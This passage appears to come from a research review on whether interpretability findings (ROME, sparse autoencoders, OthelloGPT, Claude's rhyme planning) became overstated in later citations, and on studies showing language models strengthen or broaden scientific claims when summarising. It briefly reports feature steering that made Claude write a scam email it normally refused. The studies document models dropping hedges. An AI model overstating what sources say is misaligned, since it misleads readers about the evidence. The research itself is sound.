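The narrower claims have held up well. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changes in training that strengthened induction heads also improved in-context learning. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced two small Qwen models to guessing on artificial token sequences, although a third, with 3 billion weights, still did better than chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated only the strongest induction head in each of eight small models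 and measured how well the models completed copied sequences. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did as much harm as ablating the head, or more, so the paper concludes only that induction circuits are "causally implicated" in in-context learning and states that it is not claiming attention matters more than the MLP.

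## Did other well-known interpretability findings become overstated?

About half of the sampled sentences citing the induction-head claim kept its hedge. Four other well-known findings turned out differently. A finding may be stated more confidently as it is cited, but it may also have been strongly worded from the start, been confirmed by later evidence, or kept its hedge as it spread. The outcome can also differ between parts of a single finding.

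### Facts in the middle layers

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which parts of the model supply the answer. They developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the words that name the subject, so the model usually loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run:

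effect = P(answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise)

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At that token, restoring the output of the MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately) recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

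This is evidence about which activations matter while the model answers. To find out whether the weights there store the fact, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite it. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix *W* in an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (what the model associates with it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a new value *v*\* and looks for a matrix *Ŵ* that satisfies

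*Ŵk*\* = *v*\*

while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on 96.4% of reworded prompts. It still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing.

Meng and colleagues are tentative about inferring from their tracing results where facts are stored. They "hypothesize" that these MLPs recall facts about the subject, and "conjecture" that the model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, so they aren't claiming that each fact has its own layer. They also acknowledge that they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They are more confident after the editing experiments, which they describe as confirming that facts "are indeed stored" in these MLPs. They add that the evidence suggests they accurately understand both where and how the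 model stores facts.

Several later papers state the claim even more firmly. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), in a passage on "the single mechanism" of factual recall, credits Meng and colleagues with showing that factual information "is found in" GPT-2's middle MLPs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts their paper among studies that give "strong empirical evidence" that MLPs are a locus of factual storage in large language models. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats successful editing as "a mechanistic basis for where parametric knowledge resides". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls recall through MLPs "empirically validated", though it cites other experiments for this.

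*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meng and colleagues found storage in "shallow-layer" weights, although they wrote "middle". The slip is understandable, because layer 15 is less than a third of the way through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

Other papers described the result more cautiously. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses it to argue that some models have tacit knowledge, but calls the evidence "preliminary" and says that Meng and colleagues "suggest" where facts are stored. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) claims only that "at least some forms of knowledge" can be edited locally. It also notes that most editing research is about simple facts, which may not be typical of what models learn.

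All of these restatements came at least two years after a direct test of whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that the six-billion-weight model GPT-J reproduced correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it identifies.

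Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But the results were much the same with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model. Even when Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

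Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, but suggest that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. To explain this, they suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. This resembles the earlier conjecture about interchangeable middle layers, except that edits also worked outside the middle, at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28. The result undermines the inference that a successful edit confirms where the fact was, which *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* still makes.

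The tracing result itself has held up in newer models. Park and Jo (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) found the same early-to-middle MLP site in two ordinary language models and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing pattern in the small open model Gemma-2-2B.

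It is less clear how precisely tracing can locate a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-2 XL for the city of the Eiffel Tower in three ways, and tracing pointed to a different layer each time (16, 12 and 20). They also edited the model to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Before the edit, the model's intermediate activations first pointed to South Africa at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was already the leading answer at layer 24, which suggests that the edit added a shortcut rather than simply replacing the stored fact.

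These are a few examples from one model, which Benz and colleagues used to demonstrate a software tool. Yet in a heading they call tracing "a poor predictor for knowledge localization", so critics can overstate their findings too. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit, and infers "highly localized factual storage" in the model Qwen3-8B from effects that stay high across ten of its 36 layers (8 to 17).

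Later evidence therefore confirms that MLPs in this region matter for recalling simple facts. The claim that these MLPs store the facts was strongly worded from the start, and papers that cited it worded it more strongly still.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer in their original paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In their announcement, they kept that limit by referring to "small transformer models". They also admitted that they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

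Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, the largest with 34 million features. Some features responded to a concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sycophancy, deception and insecure code.

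Templeton and colleagues tested whether features affected behaviour by fixing them at unusually high values. When they fixed a feature for scam emails at ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused. They pointed out, in describing a similar experiment with hateful text, that forcing a feature in this way doesn't show how the model behaves normally.

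"Scaling Monosemanticity" included unusually prominent cautions. Its introduction calls the research "very preliminary" and warns readers not to infer too much from the existence of a deception feature, because knowing about lies is different from lying. The section on safety says that the researchers had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. They believed they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They also had no direct way to measure success, because the SAE's training objective was only a stand-in for what they wanted.

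Templeton and colleagues' original web article had no abstract. The version posted to arXiv in May 2026 has one, and in this case the summary kept the limitations. It ends by stating that the set of features is incomplete and that rigorous tests of whether features capture the model's computations are lacking.

A post on Simon Willison's blog, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, summarised the result as "millions of understandable features". "Millions" is fair, because although about 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 12 million did. But nobody had inspected all of them, so calling them "understandable" went beyond the evidence.

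Feature names may overstate the findings more than any summary does. According to the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly gives "a false sense of security". The post points out that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, but the name doesn't convey this. The name "deception feature" has the same problem, and misreading it could have more serious consequences.

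Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope that a large enough SAE would find the complete set of indivisible features that a model uses. They trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small and used two existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one test, called stitching, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE had already captured everything, the additions would have been redundant and made its reconstruction of the activations worse. Some additions did, but others improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE was missing information.

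In their second test, they trained another SAE on the features themselves. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The training objective helps to explain this because it penalises active features. An SAE with separate features for "blue" and "square" needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a larger SAE can reduce the penalty by using a single feature for blue squares, even if the model being studied represents colour and shape separately.

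In this case, citation exaggerated the criticism of SAEs more than the original hope that they might identify a model's true features. Leask and colleagues restated that hope accurately, writing that Bricken and colleagues "conjectured" that SAEs "might" do this. They wrote that their own result "cast doubt" on the hope, but that they were uncertain whether such features exist at all and that SAEs may still be useful. Lin and Liu's *Position* paper then cited the result as demonstrating that recovering a model's true features "fails empirically".

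Researchers often score SAE features by having a language model describe each one and testing whether the description predicts when the feature activates. In a more discouraging result from 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from untrained transformers with random weights scored similarly to those from trained models. A random network's activations still reflect its input text, so an SAE can find patterns in them that people recognise. Joshi and colleagues cite the result in their *Position* paper as a warning that high scores don't establish that a feature is meaningful. The result doesn't undermine the interventions on Claude, which are a separate kind of evidence.

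In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple linear probes on the model's ordinary activations did better than probes that used SAE features, especially on kinds of prompts absent from the training data, and the team decided to make SAE research a lower priority. Templeton and colleagues had found that SAE features did better than probes built from only a few examples. Those probes were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model, but they wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether this was a compelling advantage in practice. DeepMind's result suggests that it isn't when labelled examples are plentiful and the concept is known in advance. SAEs may still help researchers find concepts that they didn't think to look for.

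Researchers still use SAEs in 2026, but fewer expect them to produce a definitive list of a model's concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift towards judging interpretability tools by measurable results on particular tasks. *Circuit-Diff* uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to trace how editing a fact changes a model's computation. The transcoder became much less accurate as the number of edits grew, so the experiments edit one fact at a time.

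The hedge mostly remained in this case, which counts against the idea that tentative interpretability findings routinely become confident claims. Researchers tested a claim that was originally labelled a conjecture, and much of it failed. Readers who knew SAE features mainly by their names may have been more surprised by this result.

### A board-game model's world model

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model's input was only the names of the squares played, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it kept track of the board or relied on surface patterns.

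Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, but slightly more complex, nonlinear probes got fewer than 2% wrong. They then changed the activations so that the probe would read a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This intervention, unlike the probes alone, is evidence that the model uses the information. The abstract describes the result as "evidence of" a nonlinear representation of the board.

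Leask and colleagues later restated the finding, writing that transformers "explicitly represent the board state". This drops both "evidence of" and "nonlinear". New evidence had appeared since 2022, and without it the change would count as hardening.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if they are trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. The model represented discs this way, so a black disc's label changed from one turn to the next. Simple directions in the activations were then enough both to read the board and to alter the model's moves. Bricken and colleagues describe this as resolving an apparent counterexample to the idea that features are directions. Templeton and colleagues also conclude from it that researchers who choose a probe's labels in advance can miss the concept that the model uses.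 Leask and colleagues, who include Nanda, were justified in their firmer wording, although their sentence cites only the original paper.

It is harder to settle whether the board representation is evidence of a "world model". *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reports that the model seems to compute the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, one rule might be that if a disc was just played on a certain square and the squares beside it were occupied, particular discs have been flipped. The post's evidence could not rule out that the model also learned a more compact algorithm.

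This reading is compatible with the earlier findings, because local rules can together represent the board. But it weakens the impression that the model understands Othello as a person does, through a few general rules.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a stricter test based only on the model's outputs. A model that tracks the game should allow the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should distinguish lists that lead to different positions. A model trained on randomly generated games and one trained on championship games both nearly always made legal moves, but only the first did well on the stricter test. Human experts avoid bad moves, so their games probably cover less of what the rules allow.

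Later evidence confirmed the narrow claim that an Othello model can represent the board and use that representation, though the representation turned out to be simpler than Li and colleagues proposed. The broader phrase is still ambiguous, because someone who hears that language models have "world models" may imagine a general understanding of how the world works, which no experiment with a small Othello model could establish.

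### Planning rhymes in Claude

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used transcoders to approximate the model's MLPs with more interpretable features and drew a graph of how those features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

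Their best-known example is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a second line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. The whole line changed, not just its last word, which is good evidence that Claude had chosen the rhyme in advance.

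Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. Even those captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic's announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, repeated that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and added that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. But the announcement also stated without qualification that Claude plans what it will say many words ahead.

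The press coverage followed that pattern. VentureBeat's headline was that Anthropic's scientists had exposed how AI "actually 'thinks'" and found that it "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". MIT Technology Review's headline was *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model*, which readers could take to mean that the method works on any prompt. But in the article, one of the researchers estimates that they may be seeing only a few percent of what is going on.

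The one-in-four figure describes how often the method produced a useful explanation, not how likely it is that Claude plans its rhymes. The interventions support the planning claim for the poems tested, regardless of how the method performed on other prompts. The low success rate matters more to whether researchers can explain an arbitrary answer from Claude, and whether the mechanisms they found are typical. They may not be, because the method may have succeeded on prompts where the model does something unusually easy to see.

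The planning result also doesn't hold for every model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues defined tests to distinguish planning from choosing each word as it comes. They found that Gemma-2-2B wrote the same kind of poem without planning the rhyme. On programming problems, it planned only sometimes, even when the tasks were similar. Gemma-2-2B is a small model, so the result is little evidence of whether larger ones plan, but it rules out the claim that language models in general plan rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

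Anthropic already worded the claim about planning strongly in its announcement, and the headlines went little further. The hedge about the method remained in the announcement and in at least one news article, but not in the headlines.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

All four findings are famous, and famous results attract more loose citations than obscure ones, but also more attempts to test them. An overstated claim from a little-read paper might go unchecked for years, though the few specialists who read such a paper might also cite a carefully worded claim faithfully. The restatements aren't a random sample either, and a sentence taken from a literature review may leave out a qualification that the same authors give elsewhere.

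A representative sample of interpretability findings would be hard to draw. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched academic databases for research on mechanistic interpretability. Their searches missed relevant work because many papers don't use the term and much of the field's research appears on blogs and forums that the databases don't cover. They also returned unrelated papers on mechanisms in fields such as biology and physics. Two of the results discussed here, DeepMind's report on SAEs and the post on Othello heuristics, first appeared as online posts, so a study that sampled only indexed papers would have missed both.

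## Do language models remove hedges when they summarise research?

Most language models that researchers have tested tend to make findings sound broader or more certain when summarising or rephrasing them. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models and tasks, and some recent models do the opposite when a user asks them to check a paper's claims. In all these experiments the model had the source text in its prompt, whereas AI research assistants have to find the papers they cite.

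### Broader conclusions

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reported the first large test. It used 4,900 summaries from ten models, which newer ones have since replaced. Most of the summaries covered 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals. The other 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

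A conclusion counted as "generalised" if it had any of three markers. The first was a generic statement, which describes a whole category without saying how many members it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied. The third was advice, such as that doctors should recommend a therapy. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide were better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

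Overall, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were about twice the odds for the abstract it was based on. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds doesn't double the chance. Generalised conclusions appeared in 54% of the original abstracts, and doubling those odds gives a chance of about 70%.

The difference was larger for full articles. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. These experts were writing for other specialists in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might generalise more.

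Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table gives the number of generalised summaries for the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had generalised conclusions themselves.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
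| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the abstracts, and they suggest using Claude to summarise research. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 of its summaries of the medical abstracts, compared with 19 for Claude 2. In 22 cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a generalised conclusion that the abstract lacked, and in only two it removed one that the abstract had, a split that would almost never arise by chance. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did differ significantly, but it generalised in 41 summaries, only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its p-value of 0.047 is above the threshold of 0.025 that they had set.

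Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the source text and did not assess whether the evidence justified broader conclusions, so some of the broader conclusions may have been correct. Their standard is reasonable because readers of a summary want to know what the paper concluded.

### Wider scope with the hedges intact

Many of the generalised summaries still contained words like "suggests" and "may". One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those who took aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary added "suggests", but it left out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period and changed the past tense to the present. Judged only by its hedging words,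 it would seem more cautious than the abstract, even though its claim is broader.

A model can misstate a claim's scope and its certainty separately, so a test of one doesn't replace a test of the other. LLaMA 3.3 70B widened scope more than any other model in the 2025 test, but in a later test of certainty on single scientific sentences, it made claims weaker about as often as it made them stronger.

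### From "may" to "is"

That later test is Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They studied certainty distortion, a change in expressed confidence when a model rewrites a text with the aim of keeping its meaning. If *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change for one example is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

and the rate of certainty distortion is the share of examples in which δ is not zero. A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain.

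Measuring *c* is difficult. Belem and colleagues tried classifiers that other researchers had trained to score certainty, but the scores bunched together at the top. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore estimated the direction of δ by comparing the two texts. They gave each pair to the language model GPT-5.4 mini without identifying the source text, and it chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as unchanged if the two answers favoured different texts.

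To check the model judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). The model's judgements correlated better with the average human judgement than a typical participant's did (rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for the average of many readers, but an individual reader may well not notice a given change.

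In the main experiment, five models either paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 500 abstracts from five fields and summarised each in one sentence.

| Model | Paraphrased sentences that changed | News rewrites that changed | Increases per decrease, single sentences | Increases per decrease, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
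| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Even when asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the sentences. For instance, one sentence described factors that "appear to" influence antibiotic prescribing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. The models changed certainty more often when they rewrote the sentences as news. Human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the same findings, a lower share than any of the models, but the comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims.

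The models changed fewer sentences from chest X-ray reports, between 12.5% and 38.3% depending on the model and the task. Here too, most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, strengthening 0.6 claims for every one it weakened.

These percentages count any change the judge detected, however slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the changes the judge rated as clear, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still had more increases than decreases.

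Some of the slight changes are probably noise. In a check that used an earlier version of its instructions, the judge marked a difference in certainty in 13 of 100 pairs that other models had written to be equally certain (nine increases and four decreases). Human readers also disagreed about which of these pairs matched. Still, the check suggests that the 12.5% rate for simplified X-ray sentences may be little more than noise, while the 75% rate for news rewrites is too high to be mostly noise.

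In the abstracts, increases outnumbered decreases by between 3.1 and 11.3 to one. This is the most lopsided result in the study, but also the least secure, because the judge first had to match each claim in the abstract to its counterpart in the rewrite, and nobody has checked its judgements on these abstracts against human ones. Only 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed. The method also compares only claims that appear in both texts, so it would miss a limitation that the rewrite left out. The abstracts of the cancer prediction studies described earlier left out the main text's advice about validation in the same way.

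### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three of the families. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better than the smaller Gemini model (69.5% and 75.3%), and GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (46.1% and 44.3%). On the X-ray sentences, model size made no consistent difference.

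Model families differed more in the direction of their changes than in how often they changed certainty overall. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of the news rewrites, so it must have lowered it in about 31%. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 49.9% and lowered it in about 20%. A user who has learned to distrust confident summaries from one model could therefore be wrong to distrust them from another.

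### Repeated rewriting

A finding may pass through a language model more than once, for example if a model's summary of a paper goes into a blog post and someone then asks a model to summarise the post. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total. They compared every version with the original.

For scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round, and later rounds added little in either direction. For X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat. One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs), moved to "may be present" and ended with "are present".

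The X-ray reports use words that express uncertainty about three times as often as the scientific sentences do, 4.84 per hundred words against 1.54. This gives a model more hedges to remove or weaken, and some of the changes strengthened a claim gradually rather than by dropping a single "may". Belem and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

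Neither pattern fits the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk. If each round had made 20% of the remaining X-ray sentences more certain, 67% would have sounded more certain after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵), not 40%. Some sentences seem to survive repeated paraphrasing by the same model if they survive the first round. But each chain used a single model and a single task. A real chain might run through several models with different habits, or turn a paraphrase into a summary and then a news story, and each change of task could remove hedges that had survived the earlier steps.

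### Does a lower temperature help?

The two studies disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word. The model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the chance of choosing token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. At a low temperature the highest-scoring token nearly always wins. At zero the model simply takes it every time.

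| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as an error | A generic, present-tense or advisory conclusion | Any change in expressed certainty |
| Task | Summarising an abstract | Paraphrasing a sentence or rewriting it as news |
| Models | Up to early 2025, and only some of them at temperature 0 | Five models still in use in spring 2026 |
| Settings compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1, with the least likely words excluded |
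| Result at temperature 0 | 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion | 9–20% more distortion, mostly towards certainty |

The results can both be right, because temperature 0 makes a model use its most probable wording every time, whether or not that wording is cautious. Suppose a model summarising a trial gives "reduced" a 60% chance and "reduces" a 40% chance. At temperature 1 it will use the present tense four times in ten, and at temperature 0 it never will. Suppose also that, when rewriting "may be", it gives "is" a 60% chance and "may be" a 40% chance. At temperature 1 it will keep the hedge four times in ten, and at temperature 0 it will always drop it. Temperature 0 would then make the same model more accurate about a finding's scope but less accurate about its certainty.

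That explanation is untested, because neither study scored the same outputs for both kinds of error. The difference could also come from the models. Only 400 of the 4,900 summaries in the 2025 study used temperature 0, so its result at that setting may depend on a few models that people no longer use. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0 for important summaries, but the later evidence suggests that users can't rely on it to preserve hedges.

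### Does it help to ask?

Belem and colleagues also added instructions to their prompts for scientific sentences, telling the models first to preserve the meaning, then also not to hallucinate (make things up), and finally to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the share that changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

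The instructions about meaning and hallucination reduced increases and decreases in certainty by about the same proportion, so increases still outnumbered decreases. Only the instruction about certainty made them roughly equal. This helps someone who reads hundreds of summaries, because the errors would no longer be mostly in one direction. It is less useful to someone who reads only one, because about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty and the reader can't tell which. As with the other figures, some of that 40% is probably slight change or noise from the judge.

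This looks more hopeful than the 2025 study, in which asking for accuracy backfired, but the two instructions differ. A model can follow an instruction to avoid inaccuracies and still write a general statement like "dulaglutide is effective", because that isn't obviously inaccurate. Naming the property that the summary should keep seems more promising, so a user who cares about scope might ask the model to keep the sample, the dose and the tense. Neither study tried that, but Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make their systems summarise results in the past tense by default.

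### Why models might do this

Shortening the text partly explains why models drop hedges. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still increased certainty about 45–55% of the time.

Copying the source closely may not do much to preserve hedges either. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) compared one-line summaries of biomedical abstracts by five open models with researchers' summaries of the same papers. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were absent from the abstract, compared with 46% in the researchers'. The study did not measure hedges, but a summary can leave out a word such as "may" without adding any new ones.

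When Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported each claim, the answers had almost no relationship to whether the models strengthened or weakened it (a rank correlation of about −0.1). They also ruled out random sampling as the cause of the distortion, which grew when they removed the randomness.

That leaves two explanations that nobody has tested properly. One is that models learn the conventions of each kind of writing from their training data. Science journalism favours "scientists have discovered", while radiologists have standard phrases for degrees of doubt. This would fit the higher rates for news and the lower rates for X-ray reports, but it wouldn't explain why models also strengthen claims when they simply paraphrase scientific sentences.

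The other possible explanation, which both studies raise, is that the later stages of training reward confidence. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer confident-sounding answers. Belem and colleagues cite research in which such training made models favour confident wording when they answered questions, but nobody has shown that it has the same effect when they rewrite text. A direct test would be to have a model rewrite the same sentences before and after this training. Peters and Chin-Yee see a hint of the effect in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a preview when they tested it and generalised less than most of the other new models. One model is weak evidence, especially as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a finished product and scored nearly the same.

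They speculate that asking for accuracy backfired because telling a model to avoid inaccuracies works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they acknowledge that this explanation is also untested.

### How models rate generic statements

Models may also write generic statements because they treat such statements as good descriptions of evidence. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) presented 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

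Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generic versions as less widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. The gap between the models and laypeople was larger for credibility, at 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek.

When people were asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of those who chose an option preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version in 52% of its responses, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it in only 4% of its responses, even though it also rated generic statements as very widely applicable. It seems, then, that a model's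 ratings alone aren't enough to predict how it would choose to write.

Peters and colleagues don't interpret the ratings as beliefs, and they treat the link to summaries as a possibility. Fifty responses from one model are also much more alike than responses from fifty people, so the comparison is strong evidence about the two chatbots but not about models in general.

Using the past tense, as proposed, may not be enough for lay readers. Laypeople thought past-tense conclusions applied only somewhat less widely than generic ones, so a summary that keeps "reduced" may still leave them with the broad version. Experts noticed the difference more. Many participants also thought "might" was too vague to be worth saying, and preferred "the study suggests", which ties the claim to a particular piece of evidence.

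### Passing on the abstract's own spin

A faithful summary of an overstated abstract is still overstated. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models detect this kind of overstatement. The study used 30 abstracts that presented cancer treatments favourably even though the trials had found no significant difference in the main outcome. It paired each abstract with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. One original concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective".

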